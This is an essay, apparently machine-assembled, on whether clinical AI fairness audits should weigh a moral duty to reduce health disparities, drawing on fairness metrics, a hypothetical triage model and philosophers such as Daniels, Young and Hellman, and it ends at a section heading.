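# Should clinical AI fairness audits weigh the moral obligation to reduce healthcare disparities?

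## What a clinical fairness audit measures, and what a health disparity is

A clinical fairness audit is a structured check of whether a clinical AI system treats or serves some groups of patients differently from others. Developers, hospitals and outside researchers run these audits before a system goes into use or while staff are using it. They mostly compare how often the system is wrong for different groups, such as women and men, Black and white patients, or insured and uninsured patients. Patient groups already differ in health and in access to care before a system is introduced, and some clinicians and ethicists hold that an audit should also judge how the system affects those gaps.

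A hypothetical hospital must decide whether to approve a triage model, software that reads a nurse's note and rates how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The hospital serves a richer district and a poorer one, where people have worse health. Staff test the model on the records of 1,000 patients from each district. Of these, 200 patients from the poorer district and 100 from the richer one needed urgent care. In both groups, the model catches 90 percent of the urgent cases and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of the other patients. Its error rates are therefore equal, but it misses 20 urgent patients from the poorer district and 10 from the richer one.

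Suppose the nurses, working without the model, had missed 20 urgent cases in each group. Then every additional urgent case the model catches is in the richer district, and the hospital could not learn this from the error rates.

### What hospitals use, and what auditors check

Many of the newer systems are medical language models. These are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a prompt, that clinicians or patients use for clinical tasks such as triage, drafting notes or answering questions. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of US hospitals used generative AI, the kind that produces new text, in 2025, up from 32 percent a year earlier. The most common use in its national survey, at 73 percent of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the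 note. Some 42 percent of hospitals used AI to write messages to patients, and 32 percent had a chatbot that patients use directly. Just over half used AI to support clinical decisions, though that figure includes older predictive software as well as language models.

The developer of such a system builds or adapts the model. The deployer, which may be a hospital, clinic, insurer or health service, uses it on patients. Among US hospitals with generative AI, 85 percent had tools from third-party companies, 61 percent had tools from their electronic health record supplier, and 29 percent reported tools of their own. Richwine and colleagues take the hospitals' own tools to be mostly adjusted commercial models.

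One organisation can fill both roles. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran the language model Qwen3-235B on its own servers and connected it to its patient records. The hospital gave the model to 1,028 users, who mostly had it summarise files, find information and draft notes. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina deploys a different kind of tool, an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending the agent to all eight of its sites after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. An auditor there would want to know whether the agent works as well for callers with limited English as for other callers.

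The five-stage audit that *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) sets out for health care organisations starts by checking how many patients of each group the data contain, whose demographic details are missing and who supplied the labels, the "right answers" that a model learns from. If the labels look unsound, work on the model should pause until someone has dealt with them. The audit then compares the model's outputs across groups. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) also want the hospital to set a minimum level of performance in advance and name a person who answers for it. Checks have to continue after launch because models and patients change, so *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) treats an audit as a continuing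 process of governance.

Saleem and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of AI decision support in emergency departments and found only one that reported subgroup performance in the way they recommend. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that the better triage models were good at telling sicker patients from healthier ones, but its findings on equity were projections from assumptions, not observed effects on patients.

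### The basic fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups. Most of them come out of the confusion matrix, a table that sorts patients by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. For the hospital with two districts it looks like this:

| | Poorer district | Richer district |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, and the model flagged them (true positives) | 180 | 90 |
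| Urgent, and the model missed them (false negatives) | 20 | 10 |
| Not urgent, but the model flagged them (false positives) | 160 | 180 |
| Not urgent, and the model left them alone (true negatives) | 640 | 720 |

*Demographic parity* requires a model to flag the same share of each group. This model fails because it flags 34 percent of the poorer patients and 27 percent of the richer, but few clinicians would object, because more of the poorer patients really are urgent. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions in health, reports that medical researchers seldom use the measure because many conditions are more common in one group. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women.

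*Equalized odds* requires a model to have the same true positive and false positive rates in every group. The triage model meets this requirement. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts asthma attacks in children, which should miss attacks and raise false alarms at the same rates for children from poor and well-off families.

*Calibration* within groups requires the predicted risk to match the observed frequency in each group. If the triage model gives a 30 percent risk to 100 patients from each district, about 30 from each district should be urgent. If 45 of those from the poorer district are urgent, the model understates their risk, and a doctor who trusts it will leave some of them waiting too long. When a condition is more common in one group, a model generally cannot satisfy all of these requirements at once, so someone has to choose which ones it should meet.

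These metrics all compare different people. A *counterfactual test* runs the same case twice with only a demographic detail changed and compares the outputs, so differences in how sick the groups are cannot distort the result. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They had ten language models rate 352 children's emergency visits on the five-level scale that US emergency departments use, where 1 is the most urgent. Then they added one line to each case, such as a statement that the family needs an interpreter, and had the models rate it again. They instructed the models to ignore such details. They counted a move toward 5 as undertriage and a move toward 1 as overtriage. One general-purpose model changed its rating in 16 percent of trials, and a version that the researchers had trained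 further on triage cases did so in 5 percent.

That study compared each case with an added line to the same case without one. A shift therefore shows that the model reacts to the added line. To find out whether the model favours one group over another, an auditor has to compare its responses to the different lines. A counterfactual test also does not measure accuracy, so a model passes if it gives both versions of a case the same wrong rating. The test still has a practical advantage for language models, because an auditor can compare two versions of a discharge summary even though such summaries do not sort into "flagged" and "not flagged".

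Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 studies and found that 93 percent used group metrics, most often comparing performance, such as accuracy or error rates, between groups. Race or ethnicity figured in 56 percent of the studies and sex or gender in 52 percent. All 467 used retrospective data, meaning records of past care. Researchers can use these records to calculate how often a model would have been wrong, but not to determine whether it narrowed or widened a gap in health, because that depends on what happened to patients once staff began to act on its output.

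### Health disparity and health equity

In public health, "disparity" has a narrower meaning than "difference". The classic definition comes from *The concepts and principles of equity and health* (Whitehead, 1992), which worked out what equity meant in the World Health Organization's "Health for All" policy. Whitehead defines disparities as differences in health that are avoidable, unnecessary and unjust. Equity, on this account, means that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach their full potential for health. It also applies to health care, including who can get care, who uses it and how good it is.

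Paula Braveman (2014), in *What Are Health Disparities and Health Equity?*, admires this definition but thinks it gives too little guidance, because people have very different ideas of what is avoidable or unjust. She instead defines a health disparity as worse health among people who already face economic or social disadvantage, for example because of their race, income or disability. Under her definition, it is not a disparity that professional tennis players injure their arms more than other people do, or that old people are sicker than the young. A higher rate of some disease among millionaires would not be a disparity either.

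Under Braveman's definition, a health gap counts as a disparity if it puts a disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage, even if nobody has established its cause. This suits auditors, since hospital records rarely show why one group is sicker than another. But a critic can object that a hospital hardly owes a remedy for a gap whose causes nobody has traced. Braveman also insists that equity advances by improving the health of the disadvantaged, never by worsening the health of others. This rules out leveling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

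Together, the two accounts define a health disparity as a difference in health or care between social groups that is avoidable and tracks disadvantage. They define health equity as a fair opportunity for everyone to be as healthy as possible, which may require unequal effort because need is unequal.

"Equal" can therefore mean at least four things when people talk about a clinical model:

- **Equal treatment:** two patients with the same symptoms get the same rating whichever district they come from. A counterfactual test can check this.
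- **Equal performance:** the model errs at the same rates for both groups, as the triage model does.
- **Equal access:** people from both districts can get to the care, and to the model, in the first place. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were between five and six percentage points less likely to use generative AI, other things being equal. An audit inside a single hospital would never pick that up.
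- **Equal outcomes:** patients from both districts end up in equally good health. This depends on the model, but also on the doctors, the drugs and the homes that people go back to.

### Where the question came from

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) tied fairness metrics in medicine to distributive justice, the branch of ethics concerned with who should get what. The American Medical Association had recently called for medical AI that avoids introducing or worsening disparities. Rajkomar and colleagues thought this too passive. They wanted health care organisations to design and use models to advance equity, and they offered three ways to express that goal in technical terms.

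The first is *equal outcomes*. The weak form requires that both groups benefit similarly from the model, while the strong form requires that both benefit and the gap between them shrinks. Rajkomar and colleagues call this the most critical aspect of fairness, but concede that it may be hard to predict whether a well-meant model will help or harm a disadvantaged group.

*Equal performance* is easier to check. One example is a model that warns staff when an inpatient is about to deteriorate and need intensive care. If the training data include too few African American patients, the model may miss more of them. Which error rate to equalise depends on the use. Missed patients matter most for this model, but false positives matter most where a false alarm leads to a needless biopsy. If alerts are wrong more often for one group, clinicians may learn to ignore that group's alerts.

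*Equal allocation* means that each group receives a proportionate share of a resource, adjusted if necessary for how ill its members are. One example is a hospital that sends its few case managers to the patients it could discharge soonest. Living in a poor or mostly Black neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, so more of the help goes to patients from richer, whiter neighbourhoods. This could happen even if the model predicted length of stay perfectly, and a check of its errors might find no problem. The example draws on a case at University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and the hospital's equity committee identified the problem together. Equal allocation may also be the better standard when the labels reflect past unfairness, as in the risk score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, which used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness.

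The paper's most useful argument for auditors is that equal performance need not lead to equal outcomes. The treatment that follows a correct prediction may work less well in one group. Conversely, clinicians may make up for a weak model by watching patients more closely. Correcting unequal performance can also do harm. If a developer lowers the alert threshold for one group, the model catches more of its patients but also raises more false alarms, and staff may start to ignore the alerts. Or the developer can level down, equalising the odds by making the model less accurate for everyone else.

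These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper has no data on how often any of them occurs. Rajkomar and colleagues state their moral premise briefly, writing "As a society, we value health equity" and citing the US government's national health goals in support. They spend little time on why the duty to pursue health equity should extend to the people who build or audit a model.

### Three answers

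On the **technical-only view**, an audit should report statistical bias and leave reducing disparities to others. The auditor of the triage model would report only that its error rates are equal. Proponents argue that an auditor can measure error rates, while the health of the poorer district depends on many things that triage software does not affect.

The **combined view** holds that an audit should judge a model partly by its effect on existing disparities. An auditor would therefore find out how many urgent patients the nurses in each district missed before the model was introduced. If the model helped only the richer district, the auditor would count that against it, even if its error rates were equal in both.

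On the **two-stage view**, the audit reports technical metrics and a separate, accountable body weighs them against moral aims. The auditor might still collect the nurses' figures, but would hand them over without a verdict to a hospital committee, which would make the decision and answer for it. Rajkomar and colleagues fall somewhere between this and the combined view. They want a formal review before launch to determine whether a model promotes equal outcomes, with representatives of the affected patients taking part. An auditor could bring the same numbers to either process, so the dispute is over who has the standing to say that missing ten fewer patients in one district, and no fewer in the other, is not good enough.

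## The moral argument that developers and deployers must help reduce disparities

To say that the triage model is not good enough for the poorer district, a critic has to show that the hospital, or the company that built the model, owes that district more than accurate software. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. Health care protects people's fair share of opportunity, so a society owes all its members equitable access to care.
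2. Anyone who materially shapes access to care shares in that duty.
3. Medical language models materially shape access to care.
4. So the developers and deployers of these models share in the duty.
5. An audit is a place where somebody must check whether they are meeting it.

The conclusion about developers and deployers follows if the three premises before it are true, but the claim about audits does not follow from any of them and needs its own defence.

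### What society owes

The philosopher Norman Daniels gives the best-known defence of the first premise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care*, he sets it out in five steps. To be healthy is to function normally, without significant disease or disability. People who function normally can choose among more life plans than people who do not. Medicine, public health, income, education and control over one's work all help to keep people functioning normally. If a society must protect the range of opportunities open to its members, as John Rawls argued in his theory of justice, then it must protect normal functioning for all of them. It does this partly by giving everyone access to a reasonable range of care.

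Much of the argument depends on accepting its premise about justice. Some libertarians reject any duty to redistribute for the sake of health, and Daniels does not try to persuade them. Readers who prefer Amartya Sen's idea that justice concerns people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be, can substitute it for Rawls's principle and reach much the same conclusion.

Daniels wants everyone to function normally, so a society cannot meet this goal by making healthy people sicker. Daniels also does not ask for equal amounts of care. One common test of fair access is whether groups use the same amount of care for the same need. African American patients in the US are less likely than white patients to get important treatments for heart disease, even after researchers allow for insurance, income and education, which suggests unfair access. The triage model would pass such a test, because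 it catches 90 percent of the urgent patients from each district. Fair opportunity may therefore require little more than equal error rates inside the hospital, though it requires much more for people who never reach the triage desk.

One weakness of the premise is that health depends on much besides health care. The Whitehall studies followed British civil servants, none of them poor and all of them covered by the National Health Service, and found that people in higher grades lived longer and healthier lives. Wester (2023), in *Health, Health Care, and Equality of Opportunity*, regards this as a legitimate challenge to Daniels, but says nobody has yet made it specific enough to show how far universal care fails to protect opportunity. Daniels replies that some people will fall ill however fairly a society distributes income and education, and that only access to care can meet their needs.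 This reply supports the duty to provide care, but it does not show that better care would close much of the gap between the two districts.

International law also supports the first premise. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health. In General Comment 14, which does not bind states but carries considerable weight, a UN committee explained that care should be available, accessible, acceptable and of good quality, with special attention to vulnerable and marginalised people. States may work toward this gradually as their resources allow, but even the poorest must avoid discrimination in health care and have a plan for improvement.

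Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply this right to AI in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*. They point out that the "attainable" standard of health rises with technology. For example, people now have a claim to vaccines because vaccines are effective and cheap. Where medical AI clearly improves care or extends it at reasonable cost, they argue, a state should not restrict it needlessly and may have to invest in it. They add that better average results are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer the most injustice. These duties all fall on states, so a patient in the poorer district could cite the right to health when asking the government for a better triage service, but could not use it to establish what the software company owes her.

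Priority to the worse off is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It does not depend on a treaty or a theory of opportunity. On this view, the hospital should give extra weight to each additional urgent case it catches in the poorer district. But an urgent patient from the richer district may be just as ill tonight. The view favours the poorer patient only if "worse off" refers to her whole life, including her income, earlier illness and the home she will return to, and people who accept the view disagree about whether it should.

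They also disagree about how much priority to give the worst off. Daniels concedes that the principle of fair opportunity does not settle whether a modest gain for them should outweigh a much larger gain for people who are somewhat better off. He and James Sabin therefore propose a fair procedure called accountability for reasonableness. Decision makers look for reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant, publish those reasons, reopen the decision when new evidence or arguments come in, and make sure that everyone follows these rules.

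### Who shares the duty

Even if society has a duty to reduce healthcare disparities, a particular firm or hospital shares that duty only if something connects it to the duty. A society can owe every child an education, for example, without the company that prints the textbooks owing it too.

The plainest reason to hold developers responsible is the harm they cause. Demirchyan (2025), who works at the company Fairlogic.ai, argues in *Algorithmic fairness* that developers are responsible for unfairness that arises during development, where they chose the data and the design. But an accurate model may also make unequal errors because of something outside that process, when past injustice has left two groups with different rates of whatever it predicts. In that case, Demirchyan argues, the public as a whole should share the burden, much as it does under a progressive tax. On this account, people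 have a duty not to discriminate but no duty to undo past injustice at every opportunity. Demirchyan's example is a model that predicts reoffending, but the reasoning carries over to illness fairly well, since poverty and discrimination also leave groups with different rates of disease.

Passing on an injustice falls between causing it and failing to undo it. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the authorities divided money unjustly and she went to a poor school. An employer who turns her down did not cause this and is using accurate information, but makes the old injustice harm her again. Hellman says that someone compounds an injustice when they act on the fact that it happened, or on its immediate effects, and so deepen or entrench it. Hellman counts this as a moral reason against the act, though other reasons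 can outweigh it.

The hospital that sends its case managers to the patients it could discharge soonest fits the description, because its reason for giving other patients less help is their longer stays, an effect of disadvantage. Lippert-Rasmussen questions Hellman's principle in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, arguing that some of its appeal comes from a separate duty of proportionality. If so, cases like Aliyah's support the principle less than they seem to, though one can still think the employer had a reason to hesitate.

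If the duty to reduce disparities is based on having caused harm, it falls on whoever made the harmful choice. For example, the developer is responsible for training a model on too few patients from one group, and the hospital is responsible for using length of stay to decide which patients get limited help.

Developers and deployers may also have an obligation to reduce disparities because of what they gain. Developers improve their products with patients' data, and hospitals in many countries depend largely on public money, so it seems fair that both should give something back. This reasoning is weaker as an argument for reducing disparities. If a company owes a return to the people whose records it used, it owes most to people with long records, who are often the patients the health system already serves well. People who rarely see a doctor have contributed little data. A better argument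 is based on profiting from the injustice itself, which Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, includes among the things that can make someone responsible for helping to end it. For example, a company that sells a medical chatbot to a district because the district has no doctors is making money from the shortage. Developers usually owe more than deployers for the use of data, because they can sell what they learned from one hospital's patients to hundreds of other hospitals, but publicly funded hospitals owe more for the public money they receive.

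Hospitals and clinicians also have duties that come with their roles. A hospital that has taken on the patients of two districts owes them care that it does not owe to strangers, while the developer has no patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Telemedicine* (2026) divides the work by role: clinicians oversee the system and make the final decisions, institutions validate and monitor it, and developers have to be transparent. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) goes further, arguing that developers should share the responsibility and costs when a system gives bad advice. Even this duty would not require them to reduce disparities.

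The obligation that comes from an organisation's role therefore falls mainly on deployers, at least until a company offers its model directly to the public. The company is then also the deployer, with no hospital between it and the person asking about chest pain. The literature has not worked out these roles in much detail. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 studies and found significant gaps in their treatment of organisational responsibility. About a third of the studies dealt mainly with transparency and explaining a model's output, though this share is only a rough guide because the review sorted studies by keywords in titles and abstracts.

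The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the fourth ground for cases in which many people contribute to an injustice but few of them have done anything wrong. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, starts from clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, through chains of importers, exporters and subcontractors, most of them under pressure from the firm above. Young's *liability model* assigns responsibility to the party whose act caused a harm, which works for a factory manager who has workers beaten but not for the retailer or the shopper. Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions help to keep an unjust process going shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility carries no blame, and punishing one culprit does not release the others from it. People with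 more power over the process have more responsibility to change it.

A hospital's triage tool depends on a similar chain. One company trains a general language model, another adapts it for triage, a third may connect it to patient records, and a nurse acts on the rating. None of them caused the poverty in the poorer district. On Young's account, all of them may share responsibility for the tool's effects on patients, and the company with the most power over the model has a larger share than the nurse. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes a related argument about the tests that researchers use to compare AI models. It draws on the philosopher Maeve McKeown's idea that some structural injustice is avoidable because powerful agents could change the structures behind it, and that those agents have a moral responsibility to do so.

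Gunnemyr thinks Young is wrong to base responsibility for injustice on participation. Participation is not necessary, because people who could easily protect children from sexual exploitation ought to do so even if they have no part in the trade. It is not sufficient either, because some participants have an excuse or a more pressing obligation. Gunnemyr suggests that participation seems to matter only because most participants also cause the injustice, benefit from it, have ties to its victims or can change it. The disagreement makes little difference for a large developer, which can change a great deal, but it matters more for a small rural clinic that uses whatever model its records supplier provides. The clinic shares responsibility on Young's account because it takes part, but it may have very little on Gunnemyr's.

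### Whether the models shape access

The premise that medical language models materially shape access to care is true for some uses and doubtful for others. A chatbot that patients must go through to reach a nurse plainly affects who gets care, and so does a voice agent on a triage line. Software that writes up consultations affects access only indirectly, perhaps by giving a doctor time for one more appointment. Since writing up consultations is the most common use in US hospitals, the argument applies to fewer products than it first seems to.

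Prince and colleagues expect AI to widen access in some places. For example, it can rewrite medical information at the patient's reading level or help monitor people who live far from a hospital. They also acknowledge the worry that remote care leaves out people with poor internet connections. Only observation can show which effect is larger in a given place.

A person can use a service without having equal access to it. Daniels imagines a department whose coffee lounge has no wheelchair entrance. A colleague in a wheelchair can drink as much coffee as she likes because somebody fetches it for her, but she does not have equal access to it. Similarly, a patient who can use the hospital's chatbot only when her daughter types for her lacks equal access, though the hospital would count her as served in its usage figures.

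### Three duties of rising strength

"Sharing the duty" could mean a duty not to widen a gap, a duty not to reproduce it, or a duty to narrow it. Suppose that the triage nurses, working without a model, used to miss 20 percent of urgent patients from the poorer district (40 of 200) and 10 percent from the richer one (10 of 100).

Suppose a hospital's nurses miss 40 patients in one group and 10 in another. A duty not to widen the gap would rule out a model that misses 50 and 10. A duty not to reproduce the gap would also rule out a model that misses the same 40 and 10, which may happen if the developer trained it on the nurses' old ratings. Nobody would be worse off than before, but the nurses' mistakes would be part of the software, where they are likely to last longer. A duty to narrow the gap would require the hospital to look for a model that misses, say, 25 and 10, even if a cheaper one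 would leave the gap unchanged.

| Ground | Who owes more | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Causing or passing on harm | The developer for flaws in the model, the deployer for how staff use it | Not widening a gap and, if Hellman is right, not reproducing one |
| Gaining from data and public money | The developer for data, the deployer for public money | Some return to the public, which could take the form of narrowing a gap |
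| Professional and institutional roles | The deployer | Not widening or reproducing a gap among its own patients, and narrowing it where that is part of the institution's mission |
| Shared responsibility for structural injustice | Whoever has more power to change things, often a large developer | Narrowing a gap together with others |

The duty to narrow disparities is the most demanding and least securely supported. Its main basis is structural injustice, and Young admits that most people take part in more unjust processes than they could ever work to change. Young leaves open how people should choose which ones to work on.

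Even the duty not to widen a gap can rule out a model that helps both groups. For example, a model might miss 36 urgent patients from the poorer district and 5 from the richer one. Both groups do better than they did with the nurses alone, but the difference in miss rates grows from 10 percentage points to 13. Taken literally, the duty forbids this model. Rejecting it would be leveling down, because it would leave four more urgent patients from the poorer district unnoticed to keep the gap smaller. Prince and colleagues therefore ask whether a disadvantaged group will end up worse off or only gain less than others, and they treat the answer as one consideration among several.

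The two are harder to tell apart in an emergency department, because patients wait in a queue. If the model moves more people from the richer district to the front, the patients it misses from the poorer district wait longer than they would have without it. An auditor would have to check waiting times as well as missed cases before concluding that the model made nobody worse off.

### Leaving disparities to the state

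Many people would object that reducing health disparities is the state's job, not a private company's, because these gaps come largely from income, housing and work. On this view, a company that sells a lawful and safe product and pays its taxes has done its part, and nobody elected it to decide whose disadvantage matters most. Young also raises a practical problem about working conditions. Employers who want to treat workers decently risk being undercut by those who do not, so the state should set minimum standards for all of them. Similarly, a developer that spends a year gathering data from rural clinics may lose a contract to a rival that did not.

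This reply to the proposed duty to narrow gaps is largely right about private developers. It fits Demirchyan's view that the public should share the burden of unfairness caused by past injustice, though Demirchyan allows that the law may give developers particular tasks.

This objection is much weaker against the other two duties. Hellman concludes that people who have already made a reasonable effort toward reform and compensation still have a reason not to deepen the injustice that victims suffer. Paying taxes does not remove that reason. Calling a model safe does not help much either, since a triage model that misses 25 percent of urgent patients from one district and 10 percent from another is less safe for people in the first. Some deployers are also part of the state. In the United Kingdom and Norway, many hospitals are publicly owned and employ their doctors and nurses on public salaries,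 so they can hardly reply that reducing disparities is the government's job.

The objection also assumes that the state is doing its share. Young describes governments that are too weak, too corrupt or too desperate for investment to enforce decent standards. A company cannot excuse itself by pointing to minimum standards that nobody enforces, but it would be too much to expect it to take over the work of a health ministry. Young thinks working through state institutions is often an effective way to meet a shared responsibility. For a developer, that might mean supporting a rule that requires it and all its competitors to test their models on rural patients, or at least not lobbying against it.

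### Imperfect care or none

A hospital that takes these duties seriously may hold a model back until it works equally well for everyone. The delay creates its own moral problem when the people waiting for the model have no doctor.

Persad and Emanuel (2016), in *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments*, examined a choice of this kind between two HIV drugs. Treatment based on tenofovir, which the World Health Organization preferred, cost about $150 per patient a year. Treatment based on stavudine cost about $60, but stavudine can damage nerves and has other serious side effects. About 35 million people had HIV, and at most 15 million were getting treatment. Persad and Emanuel argued for reaching more people with cheaper drugs, which would usually do more good for the money. It would also reduce inequality, because the gap between patients on the two drugs is far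 smaller than the gap between either group and untreated patients. Untreated patients are also the worst off, so they should have priority.

Campaigners hoped that insisting on the better drug would force down its price. Persad and Emanuel answered that this might not work and puts untreated patients at risk for a strategy they never agreed to. *The Case for Resource Sensitivity* (2017) extended their argument to cervical screening, for which Botswana uses a much cheaper test than Chicago.

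Critics saw this as a licence for second-class care. Smith and Aloudat rejected it in a letter, *Dilemmas in access to medicines*, appealing to the duties to do good and to avoid harm. Emanuel and Persad (2017) replied in *Dilemmas in Access to Medicines* that refusing such drugs for fear of their side effects is like refusing to operate for fear of causing pain. *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, by a global health practitioner, makes what seems a stronger criticism. The cheaper treatment may be appropriate in some places and times, but circumstances change, and unless the response keeps improving with them, settling for a good treatment may prevent a better one.

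Prince and colleagues apply the argument to medical AI. They accept slightly lower quality in some circumstances, particularly when many more people gain access to care that is good enough to benefit them. They want the people affected to settle such trade-offs through genuine democratic deliberation. This seems right for a village that has no clinic, when the model is known to help. Three differences from the HIV case make the argument less convincing elsewhere.

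Doctors knew what stavudine did to patients, but a developer often does not know how its model performs for people without a doctor, because those people are largely missing from the records it tests on. Every patient on tenofovir needs more tenofovir, whereas a developer that has fixed a model for one group can often supply the better version to everybody at little extra cost, so "the best is unaffordable" is a weaker excuse. The argument also depends on what the model replaces. If the hospital keeps its triage nurses for the richer district and gives the poorer one a chatbot instead, it is taking care away from people who were already worse off, and neither equality nor priority to the worse off supports that.

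### From the duty to the audit

Support for including equity in audits is easy to find. Martinho and colleagues want policymakers to require audits of algorithms, and *Artificial intelligence in public health* (2026) calls for routine equity audits. But the argument is weakest here, because developers and deployers could have a duty to reduce disparities without having a duty to do so through an audit.

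The trouble is greatest for the duty to narrow gaps. Young argues that people can meet a shared responsibility for structural injustice only by acting together, and that a single shopper who stops buying sweatshop clothes changes nothing. An audit, however, is usually one organisation's check of one model. Shared responsibility also leaves people some choice about how to meet it. A hospital might help the poorer district more by opening an evening clinic there than by changing its triage software, and an auditor who marked down the software would miss this. Young also cites researchers who say that employer-sponsored monitoring schemes in the clothing industry are often ineffective, and sometimes harm the workers they are meant to protect, when workers have no meaningful part in them. A fairness audit raises a similar concern if the developer pays for it and no patient from the poorer district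 takes part.

The step is much better supported for the duties not to widen or reproduce a gap. A hospital cannot tell whether it is meeting them unless somebody compares what happened to each group before and after the hospital adopted the model, and nobody is better placed to do this than the people already checking the model's errors. This gives an auditor good reason to collect the nurses' old figures, but not yet the authority to decide that a gap is too wide, even setting aside the objections to including moral aims in an audit. The procedure that Daniels and Sabin propose requires published reasons for that decision that the people affected could accept, and a way to reopen it. A hospital committee could provide both, as the two-stage view proposes.

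## The case for keeping fairness audits purely technical

In prior authorization, a US insurer decides before treatment starts whether it will pay. The company Anterior makes software that uses language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's criteria. The software either recommends approval or passes the request to a human reviewer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) evaluated the software's fairness on 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed.

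They counted an error whenever the software and the nurse disagreed, then compared error rates by sex, age, race and type of insurance, which they used as a proxy for income. They did not require the software to approve requests equally often for different groups, because medical criteria properly differ by age and sex. They decided beforehand that a difference of less than five percentage points would not matter. A comparison passed only if the whole confidence interval, the range of differences plausible given the data, fell within that margin. Most comparisons passed, but the one for race was inconclusive because the groups were too small.

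An audit like this is attractive because it defines failure in advance, reports where the data are too thin, and avoids the question of whether Anterior has any duty to reduce disparities. People who want fairness audits to stay purely technical have five main objections to adding moral aims.

### Bias as statistical error

Statisticians call a model biased when it makes systematic errors, and they fix it with better data and better labels. Paulus and Kent (2020) give the best clinical version of this view in *Predictably unequal*. When a patient and her doctor are deciding whether she should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, both want the most accurate estimate of her risk of heart disease. If the estimate is too high, she takes a drug she does not need, and if it is too low, she goes without one that would help. No other patient loses anything when her estimate improves. Paulus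 and Kent call such decisions *non-polar*, because neither a high nor a low prediction is better for the patient in itself. They argue that an unbiased model is enough for these decisions.

Statisticians have corrected the statistical faults behind some well-known failures without needing a theory of justice. The Framingham Heart Study drew its participants from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts, and its risk score led doctors to overtreat or undertreat some ethnic minorities. Later developers fitted separate equations for white and African American patients. The risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied improved once it was trained to predict something closer to illness than the cost of care.

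Even a purely technical audit depends on someone's choice of what the model should predict, and that choice is not always statistical. Paulus and Kent describe a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die, so that doctors can judge when further treatment is futile. Patients are more likely to die in hospitals that give worse care or stop treatment sooner. A model trained on records from many hospitals may therefore give a higher risk of death to the kinds of patients those hospitals see, and doctors who trust it will stop treating such patients even sooner. Even if the model is quite accurate about who dies, Paulus and Kent count it as biased, because the outcome they care about is death under ideal care. No hospital record contains that outcome, so an auditor who agrees with them is judging what care these patients should have had.

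A larger dataset would not settle whether a difference between groups is a bias. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) warn in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* that clinical data often leave this question open. For example, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which US transplant services use to assess donated kidneys, predicted a higher risk of failure for kidneys from Black donors than for otherwise identical kidneys from other donors. Critics objected that this made fewer kidneys from Black donors eligible, but later research suggested that genetic factors might justify the difference.

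Their other example is breast cancer in Singapore, where studies found worse outcomes among Malaysian women. Researchers traced this to the women delaying examinations and treatment for cultural reasons. A developer could adjust a model until it performed equally well for these women, but the women would still see a doctor too late. Liu and colleagues therefore think clinical AI should aim for equity rather than equality. They point out that equal treatment assumes a treatment suits every group equally well, which is false for different age groups.

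Correcting the model can also mislead the people who use it. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, note that some health differences between groups are biological and belong in a model, while others come from prejudice or poor access to care. Often nobody can separate the two. If a developer removes the effect of group membership from the predictions, the predictions may no longer match what happens to patients. Staff may then mistake fair-looking predictions for fair outcomes, and the mismatch may not become clear until long after they have acted on the predictions.

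Somebody also has to choose which errors count. Anterior's main measure gives the same weight to a wrong approval and a needless referral to a human reviewer, although the first patient gets the treatment and the second has to wait. Two groups could both have an error rate of 8 percent even if one group's errors were all wrong approvals and the other's were all delays. A statistician can easily count the two kinds separately, but the reason to do so is that they affect patients differently.

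For decisions like whether to prescribe statins, this objection is still largely right. Once people agree on the outcome to predict, each patient needs an accurate estimate, and adding weight for disadvantage would only give some patients worse advice. But an auditor has to ask where the labels came from, and Paulus and Kent concede that comparing a model's performance across groups may not reveal a bad label.

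### Predicting fairly and allocating fairly

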